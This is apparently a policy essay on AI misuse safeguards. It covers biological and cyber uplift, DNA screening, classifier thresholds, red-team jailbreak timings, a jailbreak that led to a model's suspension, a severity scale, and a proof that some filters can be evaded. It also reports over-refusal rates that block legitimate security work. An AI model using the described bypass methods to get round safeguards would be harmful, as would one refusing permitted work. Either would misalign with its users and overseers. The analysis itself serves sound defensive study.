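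Nobody appears to have repeated the laboratory trial with 2026 models. The developers of the Beam model ran a test without laboratory work, comparing how much Beam and Kimi K3, an open-weight model, helped a novice plan how to reconstruct a dangerous virus. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) concludes that neither model gives novices material uplift, but acknowledges that the sample was small and contained a significant outlier, so the test could easily have missed a real effect.

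Several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because they could not rule out through testing that the models would meaningfully help novices trying to develop biological weapons, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026).

How much AI adds also depends on who uses it. Chan and colleagues expect AI to give lone attackers information and help with troubleshooting, but they expect these attackers to still be limited by their skills and equipment, while an organized group can pool both and make better use of what it learns. Filippa Lentzos, a specialist in science and international security at King's College London, told *The Guardian* that AI amplifies the expertise of organizations already able to develop weapons. The people who most need AI are therefore the least able to act on its advice, and a refusal hinders the most dangerous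 attackers less than it hinders others.

### Cyberattacks

A biological attack involves physical work that a chatbot cannot do. Homeland Security News Wire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* notes that there is no public evidence of an AI agent starting a biological weapons project by itself, obtaining the materials or making a dangerous pathogen without supervision.

Cyberattacks take place on computers, so a model with the right tools can carry one out itself. It can look for a weakness in a system, write code to exploit it and run that code, even if the person directing it understands none of this. If the model refuses, the attacker loses its labor as well as its advice, and someone with no technical skill may have to give up or hire a criminal.

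Skilled hackers broke into computers long before they had AI, and they can still do so without it. Refusing to help them would mostly slow their work and reduce the number of targets they can attack. Bengio and colleagues report that criminals and groups associated with states already use AI in cyber operations, which suggests that it saves them time or effort. It is less clear that a cyberattack could kill as many people as a pandemic.

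Laboratory automation could make biology more like computing, because the more of the physical work a model can direct, the more its refusal would prevent. Chan and colleagues describe experiments in which an OpenAI model wrote instructions for a laboratory robot, which assembled DNA correctly. OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks also connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory and tested more than 36,000 reaction mixtures, though people still had to keep the laboratory running.

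### Physical chokepoints

A physical chokepoint is a material, machine or service that an attacker needs and that someone can withhold. Plutonium is the classic example. In biology, the main one is DNA synthesis, the manufacture of DNA to a customer's specification. A genetic sequence on a screen is harmless until someone makes it into a molecule, and most laboratories have ordered their DNA from specialist companies.

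A DNA synthesis company can compare each order with a list of dangerous sequences and check who is buying. These checks work the same way whether the customer got the sequence from a jailbroken chatbot, an open-weight model without safeguards or an old journal article. Checks at chokepoints like this one therefore still work when a model's safeguards fail or when an attacker never uses AI.

Suppliers of synthetic DNA began screening orders voluntarily in the 2000s. On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a policy that makes screening compulsory for part of the American market, according to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* Once the policy is fully in force, in October 2027, anyone with federal funding for the life sciences must buy synthetic DNA from certified suppliers. These suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides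 (the units of DNA), verify their customers and report flagged orders. The policy does not cover privately funded laboratories or individuals.

The US policy on synthetic DNA has other gaps. The biosecurity expert Gigi Gronvall points out that it applies only in the United States and that some ways of modifying pathogens do not require DNA made from scratch (cited in 王, 2026, *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese summary of a report in *Science*).

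Attackers can choose among DNA suppliers, just as they can choose among AI models. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, set a target of having more than 80 per cent of suppliers screen both orders and customers by 2030. They also want to make it hard to find out which suppliers might let a dangerous order through. This could work better for DNA than for AI, because every trial order costs money and may lead to a report, while anyone can check in a minute whether a model refuses a question.

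However, AI can make some chokepoints less effective. In 2025 researchers showed that AI could redesign dangerous proteins so that screening software sometimes failed to recognize their sequences. The software companies released fixes before the study appeared, but a model without safeguards could help an attacker look for the next weakness.

### Whether screening buyers is surveillance

Screening buyers is also surveillance, but it tracks what people buy instead of how they use AI. Under the new American policy, suppliers must keep records for at least eight years, and flagged orders are reported to authorities such as the FBI.

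The previous American framework, from 2024, was less intrusive. According to a summary by the supplier Biosynthesis, companies had to check that customers were legitimate only if they ordered a sequence of concern or a benchtop synthesizer, a machine that makes DNA in the buyer's laboratory.

The chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed FAI's open letter *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). They asked suppliers to record orders and sequences so that investigators can trace a threat even if no single sequence looked suspicious.

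Even so, screening buyers affects far fewer people than monitoring chatbots would. Bengio and colleagues estimate that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week. If a million people ordered synthetic DNA, that would be one buyer for every 700 of those users. An order also reveals much less than a conversation. It may expose a trade secret, but not somebody's illness or political opinions. Chan and colleagues describe a system called SecureDNA that can check a sequence against a database of hazards without revealing either, though the supplier would still know who the customer was.

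The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, in its guidance, asks manufacturers to track synthesizers when they change hands and to sell the chemicals the machines need only to legitimate users. Such rules are a small burden while the machines belong to professional laboratories, but they would affect many more people if hobbyists and schools began to buy synthesizers.

### When chokepoints fail

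Physical chokepoints fail when an attack becomes cheap, local, fast and hard to detect. If it requires only cheap, common goods, sellers cannot tell the attacker from their other customers, as with the glass and batteries in the "easy nukes" scenario. If the attacker can do everything at home, no supplier sees an order. The police may arrive too late if the work takes hours instead of weeks, and may never find out if it leaves no visible signs.

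An attack with only some of these features may still be possible to stop. People may notice a slow project in a private laboratory, and a seller can block a fast one that requires a rare material. Cyberattacks often have all four features, since they may need only a computer and an internet connection. Safeguards in models matter more for cyberattacks because the model can do the work and there is no suspicious purchase to notice.

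Biology could move in the same direction. IFP's *Securing Benchtop DNA Synthesizers* warns that benchtop machines may become far more capable and accessible. It also argues that cryptography could enforce screening even on offline machines. The new American policy requires machines to refuse any job that a verified screener has not authorized, with limited exceptions for offline use, but Gronvall notes that it does not apply to machines already in use. An owner might also try to disable the lock. Open-weight models have the same weakness, although altering one machine does not produce thousands of unlocked copies.

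If these controls failed but attackers still needed AI to tell them what to do, safeguards in models would be the last barrier short of the kind of surveillance Bostrom describes. If the necessary knowledge had already spread, a model's refusal to repeat it would not help.

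## How well safeguards hold against determined users

When an attacker needs an AI model's help, a refusal is useful only if the attacker cannot get around it. Safeguards are easiest to maintain in closed models, so if they fail there, they are unlikely to hold in a model that people can download and change.

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI claims that its safeguards always hold. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) states that it is probably impossible to make any AI model impervious to jailbreaks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) states that any model built with today's methods is likely to have some universal jailbreaks, which work across a whole class of harmful requests. The important questions are how much work a jailbreak takes and how much dangerous help it gives the attacker.

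### How a classifier works

A classifier is usually a smaller and cheaper AI system than the model it protects. Developers train it on examples of harmless and dangerous exchanges until it can tell most of them apart. When someone uses the model, the check has four steps:

1. The classifier reads the user's request, the model's answer as it appears, or both together.
2. It computes a score, which is higher for a more suspicious exchange.
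3. The provider's software compares the score with a threshold that the provider has chosen.
4. If the score is below the threshold, the user gets the answer. If it is above, the software blocks the answer or passes the exchange to a slower, more accurate check.

OpenAI uses a second check of this kind for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. A fast classifier flags conversations that touch on biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. Another model then identifies the answer's risk category and blocks the answer if the risk is high.

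No classifier threshold perfectly separates dangerous requests from legitimate ones, because their scores overlap. A company's security engineer and a criminal may ask about the same program in the same words. Suppose that 100 of every million requests about computer security are dangerous. With a high threshold, a classifier might catch 90 of these and wrongly block 1,000 legitimate requests. With a lower one, it might catch 99 but block 20,000 legitimate requests. Catching the extra nine would then mean blocking 19,000 more legitimate requests, or about 2,100 for each additional dangerous request caught. That may be justified if a missed request could help someone black out a city, but not if it could only help them deface a website.

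Anthropic calls its version of a low threshold a "safety margin". It deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless, so that only requests that look clearly safe get through. The margin also gives some protection against jailbreaks, because a trick that makes requests look only slightly safer than they are gets the user answers from within the margin, which are mostly harmless, rather than the dangerous ones beyond it. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, than in any earlier launch.

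In a later post, Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four categories. Prohibited uses include ransomware and sabotaging power or water systems. High-risk dual use covers work that professional security testers also do, such as writing exploits (programs that take advantage of a software weakness). Low-risk dual use includes finding weaknesses that other models can already find, and benign use includes ordinary debugging. Fable 5's classifiers should block prohibited and high-risk requests and allow benign ones. They also block a large fraction of low-risk dual-use requests, a category that largely overlaps with the safety margin.

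An outside test by the biosecurity organization SecureBio shows the same trade-off in GPT-6 Astra's biology safeguards. Astra refused 82.9 per cent of the requests that SecureBio thought a model should refuse, compared with 66.2 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra also refused 4.7 per cent of harmless requests, up from 1 per cent for Sol.

Providers can make wrongful refusals less disruptive by offering a weaker model instead. When Fable 5's classifiers block a request, Anthropic sends it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a similar option to retry a prompt on a less capable model. OpenAI introduced this option along with cyber safeguards that block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than before. Falling back to a weaker model leaves users with ordinary questions little worse off, but it helps less when a security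 professional needs the stronger model for legitimate work.

### Constitutional Classifiers

The best-documented classifiers are Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which the company introduced in 2025 mainly to stop its models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They are named after a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules about what a model may help with. For example, the rules allow help with college chemistry homework but not with making the chemicals on Schedule 1, the most tightly controlled list in the Chemical Weapons Convention. Anthropic trained the classifiers on artificial examples generated from these rules.

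In Anthropic's tests, 86 per cent of jailbreak attempts succeeded against a model without classifiers and 4.4 per cent against a model with them. The company also ran a bug bounty program, in which outsiders found one universal jailbreak. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* compares this version of the classifiers with its 2026 successor.

| | First version (2025) | Next generation (2026) |
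|---|---|---|
| Universal jailbreaks that testers found | One | None |
| Wrongful refusals | 0.38 per cent more of harmless requests | 0.05 per cent of harmless requests |
| Extra computing cost | 23.7 per cent | About 1 per cent |

The first version of Anthropic's classifiers judged requests and answers separately, so it could miss dangers that showed only when the two were read together. Anthropic replaced the separate classifiers with one that reads the whole exchange. This cut successful jailbreaks by more than half in tests with human attackers, but it needed 50 per cent more computing power. To save money, Anthropic added a probe, a simple classifier that reads the numbers the model computes internally while it writes an answer. The probe needs much less computing power, so it screens every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to the full classifier.

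Few users will notice a wrongful refusal rate of 0.05 per cent, though a service that handled a billion harmless requests a day would still refuse 500,000 of them. The low computing overhead may matter more for universal safeguards, because a developer under commercial pressure is more likely to accept 1 per cent more computation than almost 24 per cent more.

Testers spent more than 1,700 hours attacking the new system and made 198,000 attempts. They found one high-risk vulnerability but no universal jailbreak, though one may still exist. If testers find universal jailbreaks at a steady average rate, 1,700 hours without one rules out, with 95 per cent confidence, only rates above about one every 570 hours (3 ÷ 1,700 per hour). At a rate just below that, a lone amateur working full time would need about 14 weeks on average and might give up, but a well-funded team of ten would need only about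 a week and a half and would not be deterred.

A jailbreak can also make the model worse at the task. Some of the techniques Anthropic's testers used lowered the model's score on a benchmark of difficult science questions from 74 per cent to as low as 32 per cent. An attacker who gets past the safeguards may therefore receive bad advice without knowing it. But the loss varied with the technique, and Anthropic expects that attackers could find techniques that preserve more of the model's ability.

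### How long expert testers need

Anthropic was testing its own product. The most useful outside measurements come from the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body whose red team (staff who simulate attacks) tries to defeat the safeguards of leading models. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) describes a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), who heads the red team, wrote that the time needed rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours for some models. This was the time it took to find a universal jailbreak, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*.

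The testers defeated every system they tried. The time this took depended on the subject, and Davies cites 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. More capable models were hardly more resistant, as differences in capability accounted for only about 10 per cent of the variation in how well models withstood jailbreaks. Davies concludes that gains in resistance come from engineering investment. Without that investment, developers shouldn't expect their models to become robust simply by becoming more capable.

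It is unclear whether the time needed to bypass safeguards kept growing in 2026. In February, the AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. In May, The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), based on reporting by *The New York Times*, reported that the institute's red team had needed about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT. This is slightly less than the seven hours measured in late 2025, but the two figures concern different models and perhaps different standards of success, so they don't establish a trend. No title on the institute's blog up to 26 October 2026 announces a newer figure. The measurements therefore support a large improvement during 2025, but not a forecast that the time will keep multiplying.

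The testers also had help that a criminal would lack. OpenAI has given the institute's testers prototypes of its safeguards, its internal rules on biological misuse and the written reasoning of its monitoring models, and has switched off some defenses so that they could test others separately. An outsider would probably need more hours than the testers did, but could keep trying for months.

Models appear to have improved during 2026, according to developers' own figures. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. On a similar set about severe biological risks, the system card gives 98.2 per cent for Astra and 10.3 per cent for Sol. These comparisons overstate the progress because OpenAI used attacks designed to defeat its earlier models. The tests also covered only the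 model's trained refusals, without the classifiers that protect it in normal use.

A user who keeps trying can get past a model that refuses most of the time. If every attempt had an independent 91.5 per cent chance of failing, the chance that ten attempts all failed would be 0.915¹⁰, or about 41 per cent. Real attempts are not independent, because a model that resists one version of a trick will often resist the next. For this reason OpenAI also runs tests in which an attacker adapts over several turns, and it counts the defense as successful only if every attempt fails. Astra did better than earlier models on these tests too.

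Once one person discovers a universal jailbreak, others can copy it, but the provider of a closed model can fix the flaw for everyone. Suppose that a new jailbreak becomes public 30 days after the provider has fixed the last one, and that each fix takes 3 days. A working public jailbreak would exist for 3 days out of every 33, or 9 per cent of the time. An attacker who needed a single answer could wait for one of those days. OpenAI expects that someone trying to make a biological weapon would need repeated help with problems over many steps, and such a person could not rely on these short periods. A jailbreak that its discoverer keeps secret could last much longer.

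### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, a report of a single jailbreak led to the withdrawal of a leading model from every user. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They are the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity.

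Researchers at Amazon found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. After the US government learned of their report, it placed export controls on Fable 5 and a second model on 12 June. The controls required Anthropic to keep foreign nationals inside and outside the United States from using either model. Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that this included the company's own employees.

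Because the order took effect immediately and Anthropic had no reliable way to verify users' nationality in real time, it suspended both models for everyone, including Americans. On 26 June the government allowed a set of US organizations to use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. Fable 5 returned the next day, 19 days after the suspension. In *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, Bove (2026) called this a "fragile truce" between the company and the administration.

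In the meantime, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in the Amazon report in over 99 per cent of cases. It also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. According to Anthropic, researchers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and considered both extraordinarily strong.

Anthropic also gave other models the tasks from the Amazon report. Several less capable models, including Anthropic's Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model that Anthropic tested, including its small model Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration of an exploit. Anthropic concluded that the bypass had allowed only routine defensive work inside the safety margin and had not unlocked any of the abilities that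 make Mythos 5 dangerous.

The company did the comparison itself and had an obvious interest in reaching this conclusion. If its conclusion is right, the safeguards had not failed in the sense that matters for mass harm, and the suspension did little for security, because anyone looking for those vulnerabilities could have used another model during the 19 days. The people who lost access included many who use Fable 5 to make software safer.

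But the government could not be sure of this on 12 June. It knew that someone had bypassed the safeguards of one of the most capable models three days after its release, and there was no agreed way to judge how serious that was. Because the model was closed, the government could at least act first and investigate afterwards, which would have been impossible if Anthropic had published the weights.

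The episode also shows that doubts about a safeguard can create demand for information about users. A provider that had already checked every user's nationality could have obeyed the order and kept its American customers. Other companies could conclude that they should know who their users are, even if they never need that information to judge a request. Sobhan notes that OpenAI also received a request to limit the first release of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

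### Rating the severity of a jailbreak

After the suspension, Anthropic published a draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale uses four factors to rate jailbreaks from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

| Factor | What it measures | When it is high |
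|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have | The output speeds up the work of experts |
| Breadth | How many targets or kinds of attack it works for | One technique works for many of them |
| Ease of weaponization | How much effort it takes to turn the technique into an attack | The model does most of the work |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | It is already public |

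The sum of the four scores gives a provisional level. Reviewers can raise it, for example if a fix will take a long time, but cannot lower it. If the capability gain is zero, the jailbreak is CJS-0 regardless of its other scores. The Amazon bypass would presumably be CJS-0 if other models could do everything that Fable 5 did.

Anthropic illustrates the first factor with Log4Shell, a serious vulnerability in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover it then, when no other tool could, would have been severe. The same jailbreak would rate CJS-0 today because every scanner already detects the vulnerability.

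This way of scoring makes sense for a company deciding what to repair first, but it is less suitable for judging universal safeguards. Suppose ten models can all give the same dangerous help, and someone has found a jailbreak for each. Each jailbreak adds nothing to what the other nine already provide, so each developer can rate its own as harmless, even though the ten together give attackers everything they need. A test of universal safeguards would have to estimate what each jailbreak would add if all the other models refused.

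The scale also applies only to cyberattacks so far. In biology, the most relevant comparison might be with books, journals and search engines, and experts disagree more about how much dangerous information people can already get from these.

### A theoretical limit on filtering

Developers improve their classifiers by finding and repairing weaknesses. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that, for filters outside the model, there can be no general guarantee that this process will eventually remove every weakness.

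Their main theorem concerns filters that read prompts. For any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there is a model that produces harmful output when given prompts from a second source, and no filter that runs significantly faster than the model can tell those prompts from the innocent ones. The assumption about speed is realistic, since a filter as slow as the model would cost about as much to run.

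The proof relies on time-lock puzzles, which are quick to create but slow to solve. In the standard example, the creator multiplies two large prime numbers, *p* and *q*, to get *N*, and chooses a starting number *x*. The solution is the remainder when *x* raised to the power 2*ᵗ* is divided by *N*. Somebody who doesn't know *p* and *q* has to square *x*, take the remainder, square that, and so on, *t* times. Using more computers doesn't help, because each step needs the result of the one before. The creator can take a shortcut because they know the two primes. Cryptographers consider it reasonable to assume that there is no shortcut for everyone else, though nobody has proved this.

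In the theorem, the puzzle conceals a harmful instruction. The model runs long enough to solve the puzzle and follow the instruction, but a faster filter doesn't run long enough to detect it.

A filter that reads answers can catch some of what a prompt filter misses, but Ball and colleagues prove that these filters also have a limit. For every model, there is another with a similar running time whose outputs are harmful by some standard, but which no efficient filter can distinguish from the first model's outputs. This holds even for filters that run longer than the model.

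These theorems prove that some models are impossible to filter, but they don't show that Claude or ChatGPT is one of them. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that the model in their main proof may behave in a contrived way. They also note that filtering answers is trivial when harm is easy to recognize. Complete instructions for making a nerve agent, for example, are much easier to recognize as harmful than a business plan with harmful consequences hidden in its details.

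The results also don't cover safeguards inside the model. A trained refusal is part of the weights, and Anthropic's probes and similar classifiers at OpenAI read the model's internal computations. Ball and colleagues conclude that safety requires access to the inside of a model, so their work partly supports methods that developers have since begun to use. A theorem about what is possible in principle also doesn't establish whether an attacker would need six hours or six years.

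Ball and colleagues reply that weaknesses which first looked artificial have often led to real attacks. They cite a 2016 case in which a thief stole over $60 million through programs on the Ethereum blockchain by exploiting a flaw that people had regarded as only theoretical. Such cases are a good reason not to treat a filter as secure just because it has survived testing so far.

### Layered defense and its limits

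In *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, a working draft from July 2026, the internet security specialist Eric Rescorla argues that it is not practical to prevent sophisticated users from misusing AI models. He considers safeguards in closed models "modestly effective". Ordinary software follows rules its programmers wrote, but a model's behavior is hard to predict even for its developers, and users can word a request in any way that language allows. He expects defenders and attackers to keep overtaking each other, and doubts that jailbreaking will become hard in the near future, if it ever does. He therefore thinks governments should concentrate on limiting the damage from misuse.

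Developers answer that no single safeguard has to be perfect. OpenAI argues that causing severe harm takes a chain of successful steps, and that it can put barriers along the whole chain. If three layers of safeguards each miss 10 per cent of dangerous requests and fail independently, only one in a thousand of those requests gets through all three. But if the same trick defeats every layer, one in ten gets through, the same as with a single layer.

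How well layered safeguards hold depends largely on how different the layers are. OpenAI trains Astra's refusals on biology separately from its classifiers so that the two are less likely to make the same mistakes. Anthropic found that its internal probes and its external classifier each catch things the other misses. A universal jailbreak is dangerous because it gets past all the layers at every step of the attacker's project.

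Developers also search for such jailbreaks, on a scale that few attackers could match. Before releasing GPT-5.6, OpenAI used over 700,000 GPU-hours on automated searches, equivalent to running one chip for 80 years. Before Astra's release, OpenAI's searches found new jailbreaks that gave help with developing exploits, and it put mitigations in place. Four outside firms found none that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious jailbreak. OpenAI's testers could read the model's reasoning and the internal rules of its safeguards. That access may explain why they succeeded, and it makes the outside firms' failure weak evidence that no jailbreaks remained.

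Rescorla and the developers disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Both expect jailbreaks to continue, and both think safeguards in closed models have some effect. Much of Rescorla's case that misuse can't be prevented rests on sophisticated users being able to switch to open-weight models with the safeguards removed. That is a strong objection to universal safeguards, but it doesn't show that closed models' safeguards are weak. If all capable models were closed and well defended, his remaining argument would be that attackers can always find another jailbreak, and the developers would answer that they can make each one hard to find and short-lived.

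Tests so far suggest that the developers are right that safeguards can make jailbreaking much harder, and that Rescorla is right that they can't be certain to prevent it. Safeguards that took experts ten minutes to defeat in early 2025 were taking them hours by the end of that year, and Anthropic's newest system survived 1,700 hours of testing without a universal jailbreak. This is probably enough to stop most people who act alone and on impulse, who are also the people who depend most on AI for technical knowledge. But jailbreaking and biology are different skills, and a group that can't jailbreak a model can recruit someone who can or copy a published technique. An organization with the money and patience of Aum Shinrikyo could afford many weeks of expert work, and one success would be enough if the model then gave it all the help it lacked.

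Some of the layers also involve surveillance. Trained refusals and classifiers can work without keeping any records, and the 1,700 hours of testing were directed at these safeguards. But both companies also analyze patterns of use after the fact, and OpenAI makes Astra more cautious for accounts it has assessed as high-risk, which requires a record of what those accounts have done. The institute's figures in hours provide little evidence of how much these measures add.

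Providers can look for new jailbreaks without reading users' conversations. They can pay testers, run automated searches and invite reports from outsiders, as Anthropic did when it opened a program for reporting jailbreaks of Fable 5. But these methods can miss a jailbreak that an attacker discovers and keeps secret. The only evidence of it may be in the attacker's own conversations, and a provider that keeps no conversations may not learn of it until after the attack.

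## Judging a request without knowing who makes it

An attacker can sometimes succeed without using a jailbreak, by asking plainly for something that other people have good reason to request. Even a safeguard that no jailbreak could defeat would have to handle such requests, and if it used no information about the user, its response could depend only on the words of the request.

### The same request from two people

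Suppose someone gives a model the address of a hospital's computer system and asks it to find a way in. The hospital's security team might ask this to run a penetration test, which is an attack made with the owner's permission and a standard way to find weaknesses before criminals do. A criminal planning to extort money from the hospital might use exactly the same words. The model should help the security team and refuse the criminal, but it cannot tell from the request who wrote it, a problem known as the dual-use dilemma.

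A better classifier would not solve this problem. By Bayes' rule, reading a request multiplies the odds that it is malicious by the probability that an attacker would write those words, divided by the probability that a legitimate user would. If the two probabilities are equal, reading the request leaves the odds unchanged.

The model could ask the user to explain, but the criminal can claim to work for the hospital. Wybitul (2025) argues in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* that current safeguards share this weakness because they infer the circumstances of a request from text the user supplies.

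How much depends on the person varies among Anthropic's four categories of cybersecurity requests.

| Category | Examples | How much depends on who asks |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, sabotaging a water supply, hiding from security software | Little, because attackers gain far more than defenders |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration tests, writing exploits | Almost everything |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems, finding weaknesses that other tools can find | Something, though most of the use is defensive |
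| Benign use | Debugging, installing updates, taking malware apart to see how it works | Very little |

For high-risk dual-use requests, Anthropic writes that context separates the legitimate from the harmful: "who is doing the work, and under what authorization?" It planned to have Claude Fable 5 block these requests until the company had better ways to limit access to "known good actors". Anthropic therefore rejects, for this category, the premise that a request can be judged without knowing who makes it.

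Judging a request without knowing who makes it works better at the two ends of the scale, but not perfectly. Anthropic acknowledges that defenders regularly use some prohibited techniques, such as evading security software. It blocks these techniques anyway because they can do so much harm and often appear in real attacks.

### What a small error rate costs

Even when malicious requests are worded differently from legitimate ones, they are so rare that most of the requests a very accurate filter blocks are legitimate. In an invented example, a service receives 10 million requests a day in a sensitive field, of which 10 are malicious. Its filter catches all 10 and wrongly blocks 0.1 per cent of the rest, which is about 10,000 legitimate requests a day, or 1,000 for each malicious one.

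If the filter only blocks requests, 10,000 innocent people a day lose an answer. If the service instead investigated every flag, it would have to review about 10,010 requests a day, 99.9 per cent of them innocent. At half an hour each, this would take more than 600 full-time reviewers. The reviewers could not tell who wrote a request from its text either, so they would have to look into the account and the person behind it, which would be surveillance.

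Suppose the service knows which accounts belong to verified professionals, who make 90 per cent of the legitimate requests, and turns the filter off for them. Wrongful blocks fall from 10,000 a day to 1,000, but an attacker who obtains one of these accounts faces no filter.

OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) compares how often two of the company's models complete the same advanced security tasks, such as developing exploits and bypassing logins. GPT-5.6 Sol, the general model, completed 1.5 per cent of them, while GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version for approved users, completed 95 per cent. OpenAI chose requests that a general model is likely to refuse, so the results do not show how often Sol refuses security work overall. Still, Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders were meeting high refusal rates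 across the leading models.

OpenAI also tested Sol without its outer filters, which is the version some approved defenders receive. The completion rate rose only to 2 per cent, because Sol's training still led it to refuse. A provider can switch off a filter for one account, but a trained refusal is in the weights that all users share. OpenAI therefore had to train a separate model for people it trusted.

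### A proposal for access controls

A provider that does not ask who its users are must either turn away many people like the hospital's security team or help some criminals. A provider that does ask needs records about people. Wybitul accepts the need for some records and tries to limit who has to supply them. His proposed system works as follows:

1. The provider defines categories of risky knowledge, such as advanced virology, and publishes the credentials that each category requires.
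2. A user asks a question and the model begins to answer.
3. A classifier checks whether the answer belongs to one of the risky categories.
4. If it does, the system checks whether the user has the required credentials.
5. A user who has them receives the full answer. For anyone else, the system stops the answer and explains which credentials are missing.

Most questions would require no credentials, and the system would refuse clearly harmful requests from everyone. Some questions fall in between, and Wybitul gives the example of how human antibodies recognize a virus. A vaccine researcher needs to know this, but so does someone trying to make a virus that escapes the immune system. The system might reserve the answer for people at recognized research institutions.

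Having the classifier check the answer helps because a useful answer has to contain the restricted knowledge, even if an attacker disguises the question as homework.

Wybitul suggests only two levels for a first version: no verification for ordinary content, and institutional verification for advanced bioengineering, chemical synthesis and advanced cybersecurity. Outside companies that already verify identities would check the applicant's work email address and ask an authorized representative of the institution to confirm the affiliation.

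He also proposes a new kind of classifier based on gradient routing, a training method that confines what a model learns from certain examples to a chosen part of its network. Virology examples would train a small module, with a gate that opens whenever the model needs that module. Opening the gate would trigger the credential check. Because the module is part of the model, an attacker could not exploit the difference in ability between a powerful model and a small monitor. So far, researchers have shown promising results with this method only in smaller models.

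The paper's title overstates its contents, since Wybitul has not built or tested the system and calls it a first step that leaves the categories and verification methods open. The system would also still involve surveillance. It would log verified users' activity for later audits and, when the classifier was unsure, keep extra logs on people without credentials for later review. He acknowledges the harm to privacy and equal access but expects better verification methods to reduce it.

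*Asymmetry by Design* (2025) suggests a similar arrangement for cybersecurity, in which classifiers let authorized "trusted researchers" use capabilities that other people cannot. It also suggests research into restricting a general model to specific defensive functions. A tool that can only find and repair faults in its owner's code is less dangerous if a malicious person gets access to it, so the provider has less need to know who is using it.

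### Glasswing and Daybreak

Anthropic and OpenAI both built access programs for cybersecurity in 2026. Anthropic at first chose the participants itself. In April it announced *Project Glasswing* (2026), which gave 11 partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model the company had decided not to release to the public. More than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software also received access.

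In June, Anthropic added 150 organizations, including power, water and healthcare companies, to its cybersecurity program, Project Glasswing (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations*, 2026). It then offered participants Claude Mythos 5. By that time, organizations had spent two months lobbying the company for access (Axios, *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers*, 2026).

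On 6 October Anthropic merged Glasswing into a program with three tiers and open applications, and moved existing members to the highest tier. OpenAI's program, Daybreak, has had two tiers since August. The table shows both programs' rules as of around the start of December 2026, taken from Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* and OpenAI's help pages.

| Tier | Who can apply | What the company checks | Limits |
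|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Defense Access | Organizations and individuals | Photo ID and possibly a live selfie; for organizations, also their legal name, address and registration number | No default limit on the number of users |
| Anthropic: Red Team Access | Organizations that carry out authorized attacks | Evidence such as accreditations, certificates or test reports | 75 people |
| Anthropic: Specialized Access | Organizations authorized to test systems such as power grids | An in-depth review with the US government | 25 people |
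| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Organizations and adult individuals | For individuals, identity and account security | The newest models keep their standard safeguards |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Organizations | The organization, its security work and its intended use | GPT-6 Cyber requires separate approval |

At every tier, whatever the user's credentials, Anthropic prohibits extortion, mass destruction of data, physical damage and any request that states a malicious intent. Applicants to the two higher tiers must also attest that they carry out background checks.

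By default, approved organizations may use the models only on their own systems, and Anthropic requires separate approval for work on behalf of customers. The hospital could therefore get access for its own security staff, but a firm it hired would need its own approval.

Biology is also moving toward verification. *BioTIER* (2026), a benchmark of which biological questions models refuse, noted in July that nobody had systematically introduced verification by institution for AI biosecurity. Anthropic has since announced a Life Sciences Verification Program, according to a personal post on bubbles.town.

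### Exclusion, false credentials and insiders

Access programs can exclude people who would use a model well. Neither company accepts individual applications for its most permissive tiers, although some security researchers work alone. If a small testing firm has no recognized accreditation or comparable proof, Anthropic requires it to have been registered for at least a year and to employ at least two certified testers.

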